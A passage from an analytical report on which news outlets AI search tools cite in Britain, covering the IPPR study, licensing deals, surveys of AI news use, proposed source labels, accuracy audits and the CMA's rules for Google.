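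The BBC's absence must also have helped the Guardian by leaving more links for other outlets, but it probably does not explain the Guardian's whole lead. On AI Overviews, 59% of news links went to outlets other than the BBC. If the runner-up there had a quarter of the BBC's share, in line with the average ratio Tobitt reported, the Guardian could have had at most 17% of the non-BBC links. The same calculation gives 11% for Perplexity. Without the BBC, the Guardian received 27% of news links on ChatGPT and 37% on Gemini. The true ratios on AI Overviews and Perplexity may have been lower than four to one, but the difference between the Guardian's shares on the two pairs of tools is large enough to suggest that something else helped it on ChatGPT and Gemini.

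Other publishers' blocks could be part of the explanation. If several large newspapers had also refused both companies, the Guardian would have faced less competition on these two tools. Archived copies of the newspapers' robots.txt files from October and November 2025 would show whether they had, and would be easy to check.

Paywalls, which hide articles from people who have not subscribed, can also hide them from crawlers. ChatGPT's results for five British titles show that neither a paywall nor a licence is a good predictor by itself:

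| Outlet | Access for readers | Announced deal with OpenAI before the test | Result on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Free | Yes | First, in 58% of answers |
| Financial Times | Paywall | Yes | Among the top four |
| The Telegraph | Paywall | No | 4% of answers |
| The Sun | Mostly free | Yes | 1% of answers |
| Daily Mail | Mostly free | No | 0% of answers |

The Financial Times and the Telegraph both charge readers, but the Financial Times, which has a licence, was cited much more often. That would make sense if the licence gives ChatGPT access to articles behind the paywall. The Financial Times also specialises in business and economics, so the questions may have suited it better. The Sun and the Daily Mail were rarely cited even though most of their articles are free. ChatGPT may rate popular newspapers as less reliable, or their publishers may have restricted its access,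 which the citation counts would not show.

### Swings in ChatGPT's citations

ChatGPT's citations of an outlet can also fall sharply without any change in the outlet's search ranking. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings remained stable. The article appeared on Search Engine Land, a trade site for search marketers that promotes Semrush's tools for measuring AI visibility. Google announces its core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking system, so the comparison implies that OpenAI makes similarly important changes without telling publishers.

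"Up to 90%" is the worst case, but a fall of that size would greatly change a ranking like IPPR's. The Guardian's share of ChatGPT's answers, for example, would drop from 58% to about 6%, close to the Telegraph's score. The report also supports IPPR's statement that sourcing "can change overnight", for which IPPR's own test offered no evidence. Minici and colleagues found that repeated runs gave much the same links, but they used the same model each time. The sudden falls probably came from changes to ChatGPT itself.

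Publishers can cause sudden changes too. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported in June that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default unless they have approved them. Reuters was ChatGPT's second most-cited news source in IPPR's test. OpenAI may well have approval, since it named Reuters as a partner when it launched ChatGPT search, but AI companies without approval could lose access. If more publishers do the same, AI companies will need a deal with an outlet before their tools can cite it, and each tool's sources will depend more on its maker's contracts.

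These swings make it risky to judge a licence by comparing an outlet's citations before and after it signs. A better test would subtract the change for similar outlets without a deal:

effect of the licence = (change for the licensed outlet) − (average change for similar unlicensed outlets)

This could be tried with the partnership OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 with the publisher of the French newspaper Le Figaro. The deal covers summaries, excerpts and links in ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT cited Le Figaro in 10% of answers to French news questions before the deal and 6% after it, while similar papers without a deal fell from 10% to 1%. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the licence reduced Le Figaro's citation rate by four percentage points. The better test subtracts the change at the similar papers, which gives −4 − (−9), a gain of five points.

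Researchers would need answers from before the deal took effect, which companies that monitor AI citations may already have. They would also need many more questions than IPPR used: even if citation rates were otherwise stable, about 680 before the deal and 680 after it for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% of answers. Running the same questions on Gemini or Perplexity would help rule out the possibility that Le Figaro had simply published more of what people were asking about.

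## Who gets news from AI, and would source labels help?

About one in five British adults now get some news from AI tools, but more than three quarters use the BBC, so probably few people depend on an AI tool's choice of outlets for all their news. IPPR wants AI answers to carry standard "nutrition labels" showing where the information came from. Labels would help most with answers that use journalism without naming the outlet, a problem that several studies have documented. They would help much less with the outlets an AI tool leaves out. It is unclear how many people would act on the labels.

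### How many people use AI for news

The best British figure comes from Ofcom, which interviewed 5,397 adults for its 2026 news report. Ponsford reported that Ofcom asked for the first time whether people had used AI to access news in the past month. Overall, 21% said yes, as did 37% of 25- to 34-year-olds. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used for news by 13% of all adults. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) describes these people as using AI "to keep up to date with the latest news", which is a little stronger than the question supports, because someone who asked ChatGPT about one story in a month would also have answered yes.

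The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, asks about the past week instead. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) used a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, from 5 June to 15 July 2025. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarised the next edition, which Simon co-wrote.

| Survey | Who answered | Period asked about | Used AI to get information | Used AI to get news |
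|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute 2024 | Six countries | Past week | 11% | 3% |
| Reuters Institute 2025 | The same six | Past week | 24% | 6% |
| Reuters Institute 2026 | The same six | Past week | 38% | 9% |
| Ofcom 2026 | UK | Past month | – | 21% |

The 2025 row explains a figure in IPPR's report. In its web summary, IPPR called AI "a new front door" to the news and then wrote that 24% of people already use AI for information seeking every week. This matches the Reuters Institute's 2025 figure for getting information of any kind. The figure for news in the same survey was 6%. IPPR described the 24% correctly, but because it follows a sentence about news, readers could easily take it for the share of people who get news from AI. It is also an average of six countries, not a figure for Britain alone.

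Ofcom's 21% and the Reuters Institute's 9% are compatible because the first is a monthly figure and the second is weekly. Ofcom's figure would correspond to a weekly figure of about 5% (21 × 7/30) if those users had each used AI for news on only one day of the month, and 21% if they had all used it every week. Britain may also differ from the Reuters Institute's six-country average.

Both surveys probably miss some people who get news from AI without thinking of it that way. In the 2025 survey, 64% of British respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Someone who looks up an election result and reads only the summary above the links has got news from an AI tool, but might not say so when asked about using AI for news. The Reuters Institute could also have overestimated how many people get news from AI, because it surveyed members of online panels,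 which leave out people who are not online.

In the 2025 survey, 54% of people who used AI for news had asked it for the latest news. Among those aged 18 to 24, 48% had used it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. The AI's choice of outlets probably matters less when someone wants help understanding an article they already have.

### How much a narrow choice of outlets matters

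In Ofcom's survey, 77% of adults had used the BBC for news in the past month. The other 23% had not. If using ChatGPT for news had no connection with using the BBC, the share of adults who did the first and not the second would be

13% × 23% ≈ 3%

The true share could be higher, since young adults use AI for news more than average and may use the BBC less, but it can't exceed 13%. So even with the BBC absent from ChatGPT, probably only a few percent of British adults get news from ChatGPT and none from the BBC.

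Most people also see many other outlets. Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* (2026) reports from the same Ofcom research that adults see about 12 news sources a month on average, and that 25- to 34-year-olds see about 18. The age group that uses AI most for news therefore sees more sources than the average adult. But these are averages, so a minority could still use an AI tool and little else.

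AI also accounts for only part of the time people spend on news. Ponsford reports Ofcom's estimate that adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, including 26 minutes on search engines, news aggregators, AI tools, social media and video sites combined.

The narrow sourcing that IPPR found therefore does limited harm today to people's news as a whole. There is more reason to worry about individual stories. If someone asks ChatGPT why their council is closing a library and reads nothing else about it, they get only the sources behind that answer, and watching the BBC's evening bulletin does not make up for it.

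Weekly use of AI for news has risen from 3% to 9% in two years, and Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news sites less, and search engines less still. If that continues, people may see less news from other outlets that could make up for a narrow AI answer.

### Trust and checking

In 2025, an average of 29% of people across the six countries said they trusted ChatGPT. More people trusted it than distrusted it, except in Britain. A year later, 72% of those who used AI for news said they trusted the answers. The two results are compatible because people who distrust AI mostly don't use it for news.

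People do not seem to use AI mainly because they trust it, though. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as the main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources.

Most people don't routinely check where an answer came from. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% told the Reuters Institute they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. Many said they checked answers about health or politics against other sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported on a British survey that Ipsos ran for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In that survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. These figures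 are what people say they do or would do, and actual clicking may well be lower.

Low click rates, a common objection to relying on citations, are partly an argument for labels, because someone who never opens a link could still notice a newspaper's name if the answer displayed it prominently. But people who use AI to save time may skip the label as well.

The Ipsos survey offers some evidence that outlet names matter to people who notice them. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited outlet, around 25% when they were neutral about it and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Publishers have an interest in this result, since it suggests that AI companies benefit from using their names. The survey had 1,000 respondents, and part of the correlation may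 exist because some people are more trusting in general.

In Yang's analysis of AI Search Arena, by contrast, the quality of the cited outlets had no detectable effect on which answers people preferred. Both results could be right if people care about the outlet when asked about it but overlook it when judging a whole answer. In that case, a prominent label could make a difference that a small link does not.

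### IPPR's "nutrition labels"

The idea comes from food packaging, where a short panel lists the same facts in the same order on every product. According to Tobitt, IPPR's full report says labels should tell users how a tool selects its sources and give them more active choice over the answers they receive.

In April 2026, Böswald and colleagues proposed requiring AI companies to use a standard label to explain how their tools generated an answer. The label would show what kinds of sources the answer relied on and identify public service media such as the BBC. As AI tools become more personalised, users could also choose the types of sources they want.

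The table below shows how a label might look on a single answer. The tool, links and wording are invented, but the numbers of links (seven in total, three of them to journalism) are close to the average for an answer in IPPR's test.

| Line on the label | Illustration: an answer to "Why are hospital waiting lists so long?" |
|---|---|
| How the tool wrote this | Searched the web today, read 12 pages, cited 7 |
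| Kinds of source | 3 news, 2 government, 2 other |
| News outlets | The Guardian (2 links), Reuters (1 link) |
| Owners | The Scott Trust, Thomson Reuters |
| Payments | The maker of this tool pays the Guardian |
| Not available here | BBC News, which refuses access |
| Change the sources | Add local news; add more national outlets; official documents only |

The lines on kinds of source and changing the sources follow the published proposal. I added the lines on payments and unavailable outlets to address two of IPPR's other complaints, that money may influence which outlets people see and that the BBC can disappear from answers without users knowing.

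An AI company could fill in most of the label automatically, because it has a record of the pages its tool fetched, the publishers it pays and the sites that refuse its crawler. The ownership details would have to come from an outside database that somebody keeps up to date.

Neither IPPR's press release nor the April brief names a body to write the standard, and no existing British regulator is an obvious choice. Böswald and colleagues point out that Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act concern illegal and harmful content. The Media Act 2024 makes public service broadcasters prominent on smart TVs, but it does not cover AI answers. The CMA's rule on attribution applies only to Google. A label that also covered ChatGPT and Perplexity would therefore probably need a new law or a voluntary agreement among the companies.

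The choice labels offer would also be limited, because a tool can only offer outlets it has access to. A button on ChatGPT for adding a public broadcaster would be of little use without the BBC.

A deeper problem with using labels against narrow sourcing is that a label can list the pages behind an answer but not everything else the tool might have used. The illustration includes a line for outlets that refuse access, because the company knows about those. It leaves out a regional paper whose excellent report came thirtieth in the search results, and there is no sensible way to choose which of the many unused reports to mention.

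Labels on single answers would not reveal concentration either. IPPR was concerned that the Guardian appeared in 58 out of 100 ChatGPT answers, but a user would have to keep count for weeks to notice such a pattern. AI companies could make it visible by publishing how often their tools cite each outlet in answers to British news questions. IPPR had to estimate this from 100 questions, whereas the companies have logs of millions. A tool could also show each user a running total, such as "The Guardian: 29 of your last 50 news answers".

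### Answers that use journalism without naming it

Labels are more likely to fix missing credit. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. 52% of the responses linked to a Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked directly for the outlet's name, the models named an outlet in 74% to 97% of cases. AI companies could therefore have their tools name sources far more often than they do by default.

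Those percentages count how often the models named an outlet, whether or not it was the right one. The researchers also queried the models through developer interfaces. A consumer app may print the outlet's name on the link itself, so ordinary users may see outlets named more often than the 28% suggests.

The missing names matter more because many users will never open the original article, so a name in the answer is their only sign of whose work they are reading. Depending on the model, 54% to 81% of the responses covered enough of the reporting that Bridgman and Owen think many people would rarely need to visit the source.

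Source labels could not reliably list the outlets behind answers that a model writes from its training, because training keeps no record of sources. The larger part of the audit tested such answers. Bridgman and Owen asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. For stories from before the end of a model's training, 74% of the responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source, which is about 68% of all responses about these stories (0.74 × 0.92). A label could at most state that the tool wrote the answer from training and did not check any sources. Even that would be useful for news, where such an answer may be months out of date.

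### Sources that don't support the answer

A source label also does not guarantee that the named outlet reported what the answer attributes to it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the largest study of this problem. According to their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini in June and July 2025. All assessed answers to the same 30 core questions, and some added their own questions about local and national issues.

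The evaluators found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem. The full study found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers.

The toolkit divides sourcing failures into 14 types. A good label would fix some, such as giving no sources or, if it included dates, relying on old ones. It would not fix others and might make them worse. For example, ChatGPT wrote that parts of Britain, such as Shropshire, required farmers to keep poultry indoors because of bird flu. The BBC's evaluator found this was untrue and did not appear in the BBC article ChatGPT cited. A label on that answer would have listed the BBC, which would probably have made readers more confident in a false statement.

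In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but still answered that, "according to" the broadcaster, he had not. The answer named a real outlet as the source of a claim that the outlet had not reported.

These examples show that an AI tool can misreport a trustworthy source, and somebody would have to compare the answer with the article to catch the error. The April brief by Böswald and colleagues is therefore wrong to say that including and labelling public service media "guarantees users that the results delivered by the AI system are trustworthy".

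The broadcasters had a stake in the study, since many of them want AI companies to change how they use public service journalism, but they were also well placed to notice when an AI tool misreported their articles. The tools have changed since mid-2025, but newer evidence still shows problems. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed because of bias or poor sources alone. Judgements about bias depend heavily on who makes them, so the 36% figure is more reliable than the 90%.

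### Partisan websites that look like local news

Naming the outlet helps little if the name is misleading. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a test by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites. Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites that look like local news. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named one of these sites and no other source.

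The published percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot. With so few, chance could have moved the results a long way. The last column applies the same Wilson interval as for IPPR's counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% | 51% to 85% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
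| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% | 31% to 69% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% | 24% to 61% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% | 21% to 57% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 15% to 49% |

ChatGPT probably cites these sites more than Grok does, but the five chatbots ranked between them could easily change order in another test. The overall rate is unlikely to apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard designed its questions with these 12 sites in mind. Someone asking about a race that no such site covers would be much less likely to get an answer that cites one.

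Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period, which may explain the gap. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so it seems no answer cited sites from both sides.

NPR's separate test of House races, described earlier, also found ChatGPT citing such sites. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting them, but NewsGuard found them in 10 of Gemini's 24 answers. The two tests used different sites and questions, so both may be right. Their agreement about ChatGPT makes that part of NewsGuard's result more credible.

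A line showing the owner would help with some of these sites. In Alaska, the Juneau Independent, a genuine local outlet, investigated two new sites covering the state's Senate race. It found that American Independent Media publishes The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, publishes The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent is not connected to The Alaska Independent, though a reader who saw only the names might well assume it was.

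Source labels could lag behind new sites. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, and the Juneau Independent's report appeared on 7 August. During those ten weeks, a database of owners might have had no information about the site. If nobody can identify the owner, as in NPR's test, the label could read "owner unknown", which would be a useful warning. The worst outcome would be a label that classed such a site as "local news" and made it look more reputable.

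Search engines also link to dubious sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false foreign claims. The test appears more lenient for search engines, which failed only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a falsehood as true or did not challenge a false premise. In most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them.

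A rule that labelled only AI answers would therefore leave the same websites unlabelled in the search results below. Still, one reason to start with AI is that a person who opens a website can look at its other articles and its "about" page, while an AI answer presents the information without that context.

### NewsGuard's ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini

A commercial version of source labels already exists. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its reliability ratings would appear beside the sources in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. NewsGuard's own browser extension, rather than OpenAI or Google, adds the ratings to the web page, and only people who pay $4.95 a month see them. Browser extensions work only in the browser where they are installed, so this one would not normally add ratings to the ChatGPT phone app.

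People who pay for source ratings are presumably already more careful than most about where their news comes from. IPPR's proposed label would reach every user because it would come with the answer, whether or not they had asked for it.

NewsGuard also profits from concern about unreliable sources, and its audit found the problem that its product addresses. Novaknown notes that NewsGuard's own analysts wrote up the audit for *Politico*, which did not replicate it. NewsGuard's financial interest is a good reason not to let the same company define the problem, measure it and set the official standard for solving it. It doesn't justify dismissing the counts, which other researchers could check by asking similar questions.

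The two kinds of label also require different amounts of judgement. NewsGuard rates how reliable an outlet is. A label like the one illustrated above would mostly give facts that are easier to agree on, such as who owns the outlet and whether the AI company pays it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argued that no chatbot can give politically neutral answers that satisfy everyone, because the American left and right increasingly disagree about basic facts. A reliability rating would face the same disagreement.

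Britain may soon face that question anyway. In June, *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) reported proposals to make content from "trustworthy" news publishers easier to find on video and social media platforms. Somebody would have to decide which publishers qualify. Reusing that list for AI labels would save work, but a mistake or political slant in it would then affect several of the main routes to news at once.

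Letting users choose individual outlets avoids the need for an official list, but many might pick only those they agree with and end up with a narrower range than the tool would have given them. Axios expects AI companies to move towards partisan products that please left- or right-leaning customers. Letting users choose kinds of source instead, such as local news or official documents, would reduce the risk that they narrow their range.

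### Would people act on labels?

A randomised experiment that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2022 comes closest to a direct test. They had some American internet users install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put reliability ratings beside links in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The ratings also did not make people noticeably better at spotting popular false claims about Covid-19. There was only suggestive evidence of improvement among those who had been reading the most misinformation.

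Labels on AI answers could work better than this, because missing and misleading sources are common in AI answers, whereas most people in the experiment probably read few unreliable sites and so had little room to improve. But labels could also work worse, because people may not see them until they have read the answer and got what they wanted. A rating beside a search result appears before the reader decides whether to click.

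AI companies can also make outlets more visible without a standard label. In July, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* that Google had begun placing its Top Stories box, a set of links to current news articles, inside some AI Overviews, in up to a fifth of news searches. The box gives readers named articles to open but does not show which outlet supplied which part of the summary.

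Labels might affect AI companies more than they affect readers. If OpenAI had to print "BBC News: not available" under ChatGPT's answers about British politics, journalists and competitors would notice even if most users did not. That would give OpenAI a reason to make a deal with the BBC, and give the BBC more bargaining power over the price.

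## Should AI companies pay for news? The evidence, IPPR's proposals and the UK decisions

The case for making AI companies pay is that their tools use journalism to write answers that replace visits to the sites that published it. People seem to click less when an AI summary appears above their search results, but it is uncertain how many visits British news sites have lost as a result. IPPR wants AI companies to pay through collective licences, and wants public money for journalism that licences would not support. British authorities have adopted only a small part of this. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features. The order sets no price for their content and applies only to Google.

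### Lost clicks and lost traffic

In its press release, IPPR supported the call for payment by writing that Google users are "almost half as likely" to click on news links when an AI Overview is present. It added that publishers predict a 43% fall in search traffic over three years.

IPPR gave no source for the click figure in the release, but it matches a July 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, so they were 53% as likely to click when there was a summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. If this is IPPR's source, "news links" is too narrow, because Pew counted clicks on results of every kind.

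The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the summaries. Google shows them more often for searches phrased as questions, many of which a line of text can answer without a click. Suppose people click after 10% of these searches when there is no summary, and after 16% of other searches. If summaries cut the 10% to 8%, they reduce clicks by a fifth, but comparing pages with and without summaries would suggest that they halve clicks. A firm estimate would require showing summaries to some people and not to others for the same searches.

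Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 its head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Search to websites had stayed roughly stable over a year, but published no supporting data. A stable total would not rule out losses for news sites, and Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing visits while others gained.

The 43% is the average fall that 280 news executives in 51 countries and territories expected in a Reuters Institute survey published in January 2026. News executives know their own traffic well, but many are also asking AI companies and governments for money, which gives them a reason to be pessimistic in public. Alongside the forecast, the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024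 and November 2025. AI Overviews spread during that year, but the American presidential election in November 2024 would have raised the starting point.

A rough calculation shows how far apart IPPR's two figures are:

fall in search visits = (share of searches with an AI summary) × (fall in clicks on those searches)

Pew's percentages imply a 47% fall in clicks on searches that show an AI summary (1 − 8/15). The overall fall in clicks also depends on how common those summaries are.

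| Share of searches with an AI summary | Basis for the share | Fall in search visits |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Trending American searches tested by Xu and colleagues | 6% |
| 18% | Searches in Pew's study | 8% |
| 61% | IPPR's 100 queries | 28% |
| 92% | Needed to reach the publishers' forecast | 43% |

The formula assumes that the affected searches would otherwise have brought an average number of clicks. Even so, the 2025 version of AI Overviews could not have caused a 43% fall on its own unless the overviews appeared on almost every search. The publishers may still be right, because they are forecasting a future in which summaries are more common and more people ask a chatbot instead of using Google. Google says AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, had passed one billion monthly users by June 2026.

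For most of 2026, Google had the data needed to settle the matter, but publishers did not. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains that Google's new report for website owners counted how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked on them. The report also combined the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers could use their own software to count visits from Google, but couldn't tell which came from an AI answer.

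Google's main reply is that its AI features make people more satisfied and lead them to search more often. More searches could make up for fewer clicks per search. If clicks per search fell by 8%, searches would have to rise by about 9% to keep visits level. Google also says it has added links within the text of AI answers and previews of the sites behind them. It made these changes after Pew's study, so the click rate may have improved since then, but Google has not published figures that would show it.

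### How IPPR's proposals fit together

IPPR argues that AI companies profit from journalism while weakening the advertising and subscriptions that pay for it. Some large outlets have licensing deals, but small ones rarely do. IPPR therefore wants collective licensing, in which one body bargains for many publishers. According to the Public Interest News Foundation, IPPR calls for a news licensing taskforce with an independent chair and members from broadcasting, print and local news. The taskforce would try to get the different parts of the industry to agree on how to license their work together, but would not sell licences itself.

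Two other proposals would give publishers bargaining power. IPPR wants copyright law to stay as it is, since a publisher cannot charge for something that AI companies may legally take for free. Tech Defused reported that IPPR also suggested the CMA use its new powers against practices such as Google's collection of publishers' content. Google needs separate treatment because publishers depend on it for traffic, whereas a newspaper can refuse OpenAI and lose few visits.

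Even a publisher that is free to refuse may gain little by refusing alone. The invented numbers below show how many visits one publisher gets from searches where Google wants to show an AI Overview.

| | Rival publishers stay in | Rival publishers opt out |
|---|---|---|
| This publisher stays in | 40 visits | 70 visits |
| This publisher opts out | 30 visits | 60 visits |

If the publisher leaves alone, Google writes the overview from its rivals' pages, and the publisher loses the ten visits that came through links in the overview. If every publisher leaves, Google has little to write from, readers go back to the ordinary links, and each publisher gets 60 visits. But a publisher that stays when the rest leave becomes the main source and gets 70. Each publisher is therefore better off staying whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if they all left.

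Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Ponsford used the phrase as the title of the August article on Google's confidential offers to British publishers. Collective licensing is one way to avoid it, because Google would have to negotiate with one body for all the content or do without it. However, competitors that agree to withhold supply can break competition law. That is a practical argument for IPPR's taskforce, since publishers would be safer with a scheme that the government and the CMA had approved.

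According to Tech Defused, IPPR thinks licences could offset lost advertising revenue but could not sustain a healthy supply of news on their own. IPPR therefore wants public money for investigative journalism, local reporting and innovation at the BBC, including a BBC-led AI news service.

### What payment would and would not fix

IPPR warns that licensing may favour large publishers. How much it favours them would depend on how a collective body divided the money. If an AI company paid £50 million a year and the body divided it by share of news links, the Guardian would receive £13.5 million, based on its 27% share of ChatGPT's news links in IPPR's test. The BBC would receive nothing, and a local paper with one link in every 2,000 would receive £25,000.

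The body could instead reserve part of the money for small titles. If it divided £10 million equally among 1,000 of them, each would get £10,000, well below one reporter's salary. A fixed minimum would be fairer to local papers but would not save many of them. Licensing money also cannot fund an outlet that does not exist, so IPPR is right that places with no local news need another source of funding.

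IPPR also acknowledges the risk that newsrooms could come to depend on the AI companies that pay them. An AI company that supplied a fifth of a newspaper's income could do serious damage by not renewing the contract, and the newspaper's editors would know this when deciding how to cover the company. Collective licensing would help, because one company could not easily punish one title. Public funding carries a similar risk of dependence on ministers, so IPPR's plan would need an independent body to distribute the money.

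The right to refuse creates a conflict between publishers and readers. A publisher can demand a price only if it can withhold its work, but if negotiations fail, people get AI answers that leave that work out. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT is the clearest example. AI tools usually find other sources, but these are not always as good. Partisan websites that pose as local news, which chatbots already cite, have a strong incentive to let AI companies use their pages for free.

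Payment would not necessarily widen the range of outlets that AI tools cite. A licence lets a tool use an article but does not make the tool cite it. The Sun has a deal with OpenAI, yet it was nearly absent from ChatGPT's answers. A collective licence covering 1,000 titles could leave the Guardian just as far ahead as it was in IPPR's test. IPPR asks for deals that "ensure a wide range of publishers are included", but a publisher included in a deal may still not appear in answers. If the government wants answers to include a wide range of publishers, the licence would need terms about this, such as a duty to consider local outlets for questions about their area.

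What publishers are entitled to sell is also disputed. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. An AI company could argue that a summary in new words takes only the facts, as rival newspapers have long done with each other's scoops. Publishers can answer that the tool has to copy the article to summarise it, and that rival newspapers did not produce their versions within seconds for every reader who asked. However courts rule, Bridgman and Owen's evidence that AI answers can substitute for the original article supports the economic case for payment.

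The proposed BBC service would give people an AI tool that is certain to include the BBC, run by an organisation with a duty of impartiality. If it drew only on BBC journalism, though, it would be narrower than the tools IPPR criticised and would strengthen an organisation that already dominates British news. If it drew on other outlets, the BBC would need licences from them and could reduce visits to their sites, as Google does. The BBC would also have to solve the accuracy problems that it and other broadcasters found in commercial assistants. IPPR's press release gives no cost or design for the service, so it is hard to judge whether the money would do more good there than in local newsrooms.

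### What the CMA ordered Google to do

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for a firm it has designated as having strategic market status. To designate a firm, the CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, but not that it has broken any law. According to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain.

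The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025 and published its draft rule on 28 January 2026, two days before IPPR's report came out. The report therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, although it strengthened the public case for it. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) set out the final version on 3 June. The rule gives the same rights to anyone who publishes on the web, from recipe sites to the BBC.

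Its first part gives publishers control over several uses of their pages:

| Use of a publisher's pages | What Google must offer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | An opt-out by site or directory | 3 December 2026 |
| The same | An opt-out for single pages | 3 March 2027 |
| Training and fine-tuning models for AI features in Search | An opt-out for future use | 3 December 2026 |
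| Training and grounding Gemini and other AI services outside Search | An opt-out, which may cover both uses together | 3 December 2026 |

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The January draft left out fine-tuning for AI features in Search. Publishers objected that Google could get round an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning on the same articles, and the CMA added it. Google does not have to remove articles that it has already used to train its models. It is not allowed to pay another company to collect pages that a publisher has withheld, but it can still use them if they appear in an open-source dataset. Publishers called this a loophole. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to everyone, so they give Google no special advantage.

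Single-page control matters because a newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave in its recipes or match reports, which readers can find in many other places. Google argued that such control would require constant recrawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers page-by-page settings for other purposes.

The second part bars retaliation. Google may not downrank publishers or otherwise disadvantage them in ordinary results for using the controls, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The CMA extended the ban to other countries, so Google cannot punish a British opt-out by lowering a site's position in America. According to *The Tiger Awakes*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, a publisher that suffers a loss from a breach can sue without waiting for the CMA to act.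 Proving the claim could be hard because search positions change for many reasons.

Google must also give publishers data on how often their pages appear in its AI features, how often people click, and which visits come from those features. Publishers can use the visit data to check whether readers from AI answers stay, subscribe or leave at once. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said that people move between the two and that separate figures would be unstable, and the CMA did not require them.

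Finally, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. It must also explain publicly how it does this. The CMA dropped a plan to make Google publish measures of factual accuracy because rivals would not have to publish theirs. It also rejected a complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, because Google's index covers billions of websites. These publishers can withdraw the affected page, which stops the error but also removes the link.

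### Whether publishers will use the opt-out

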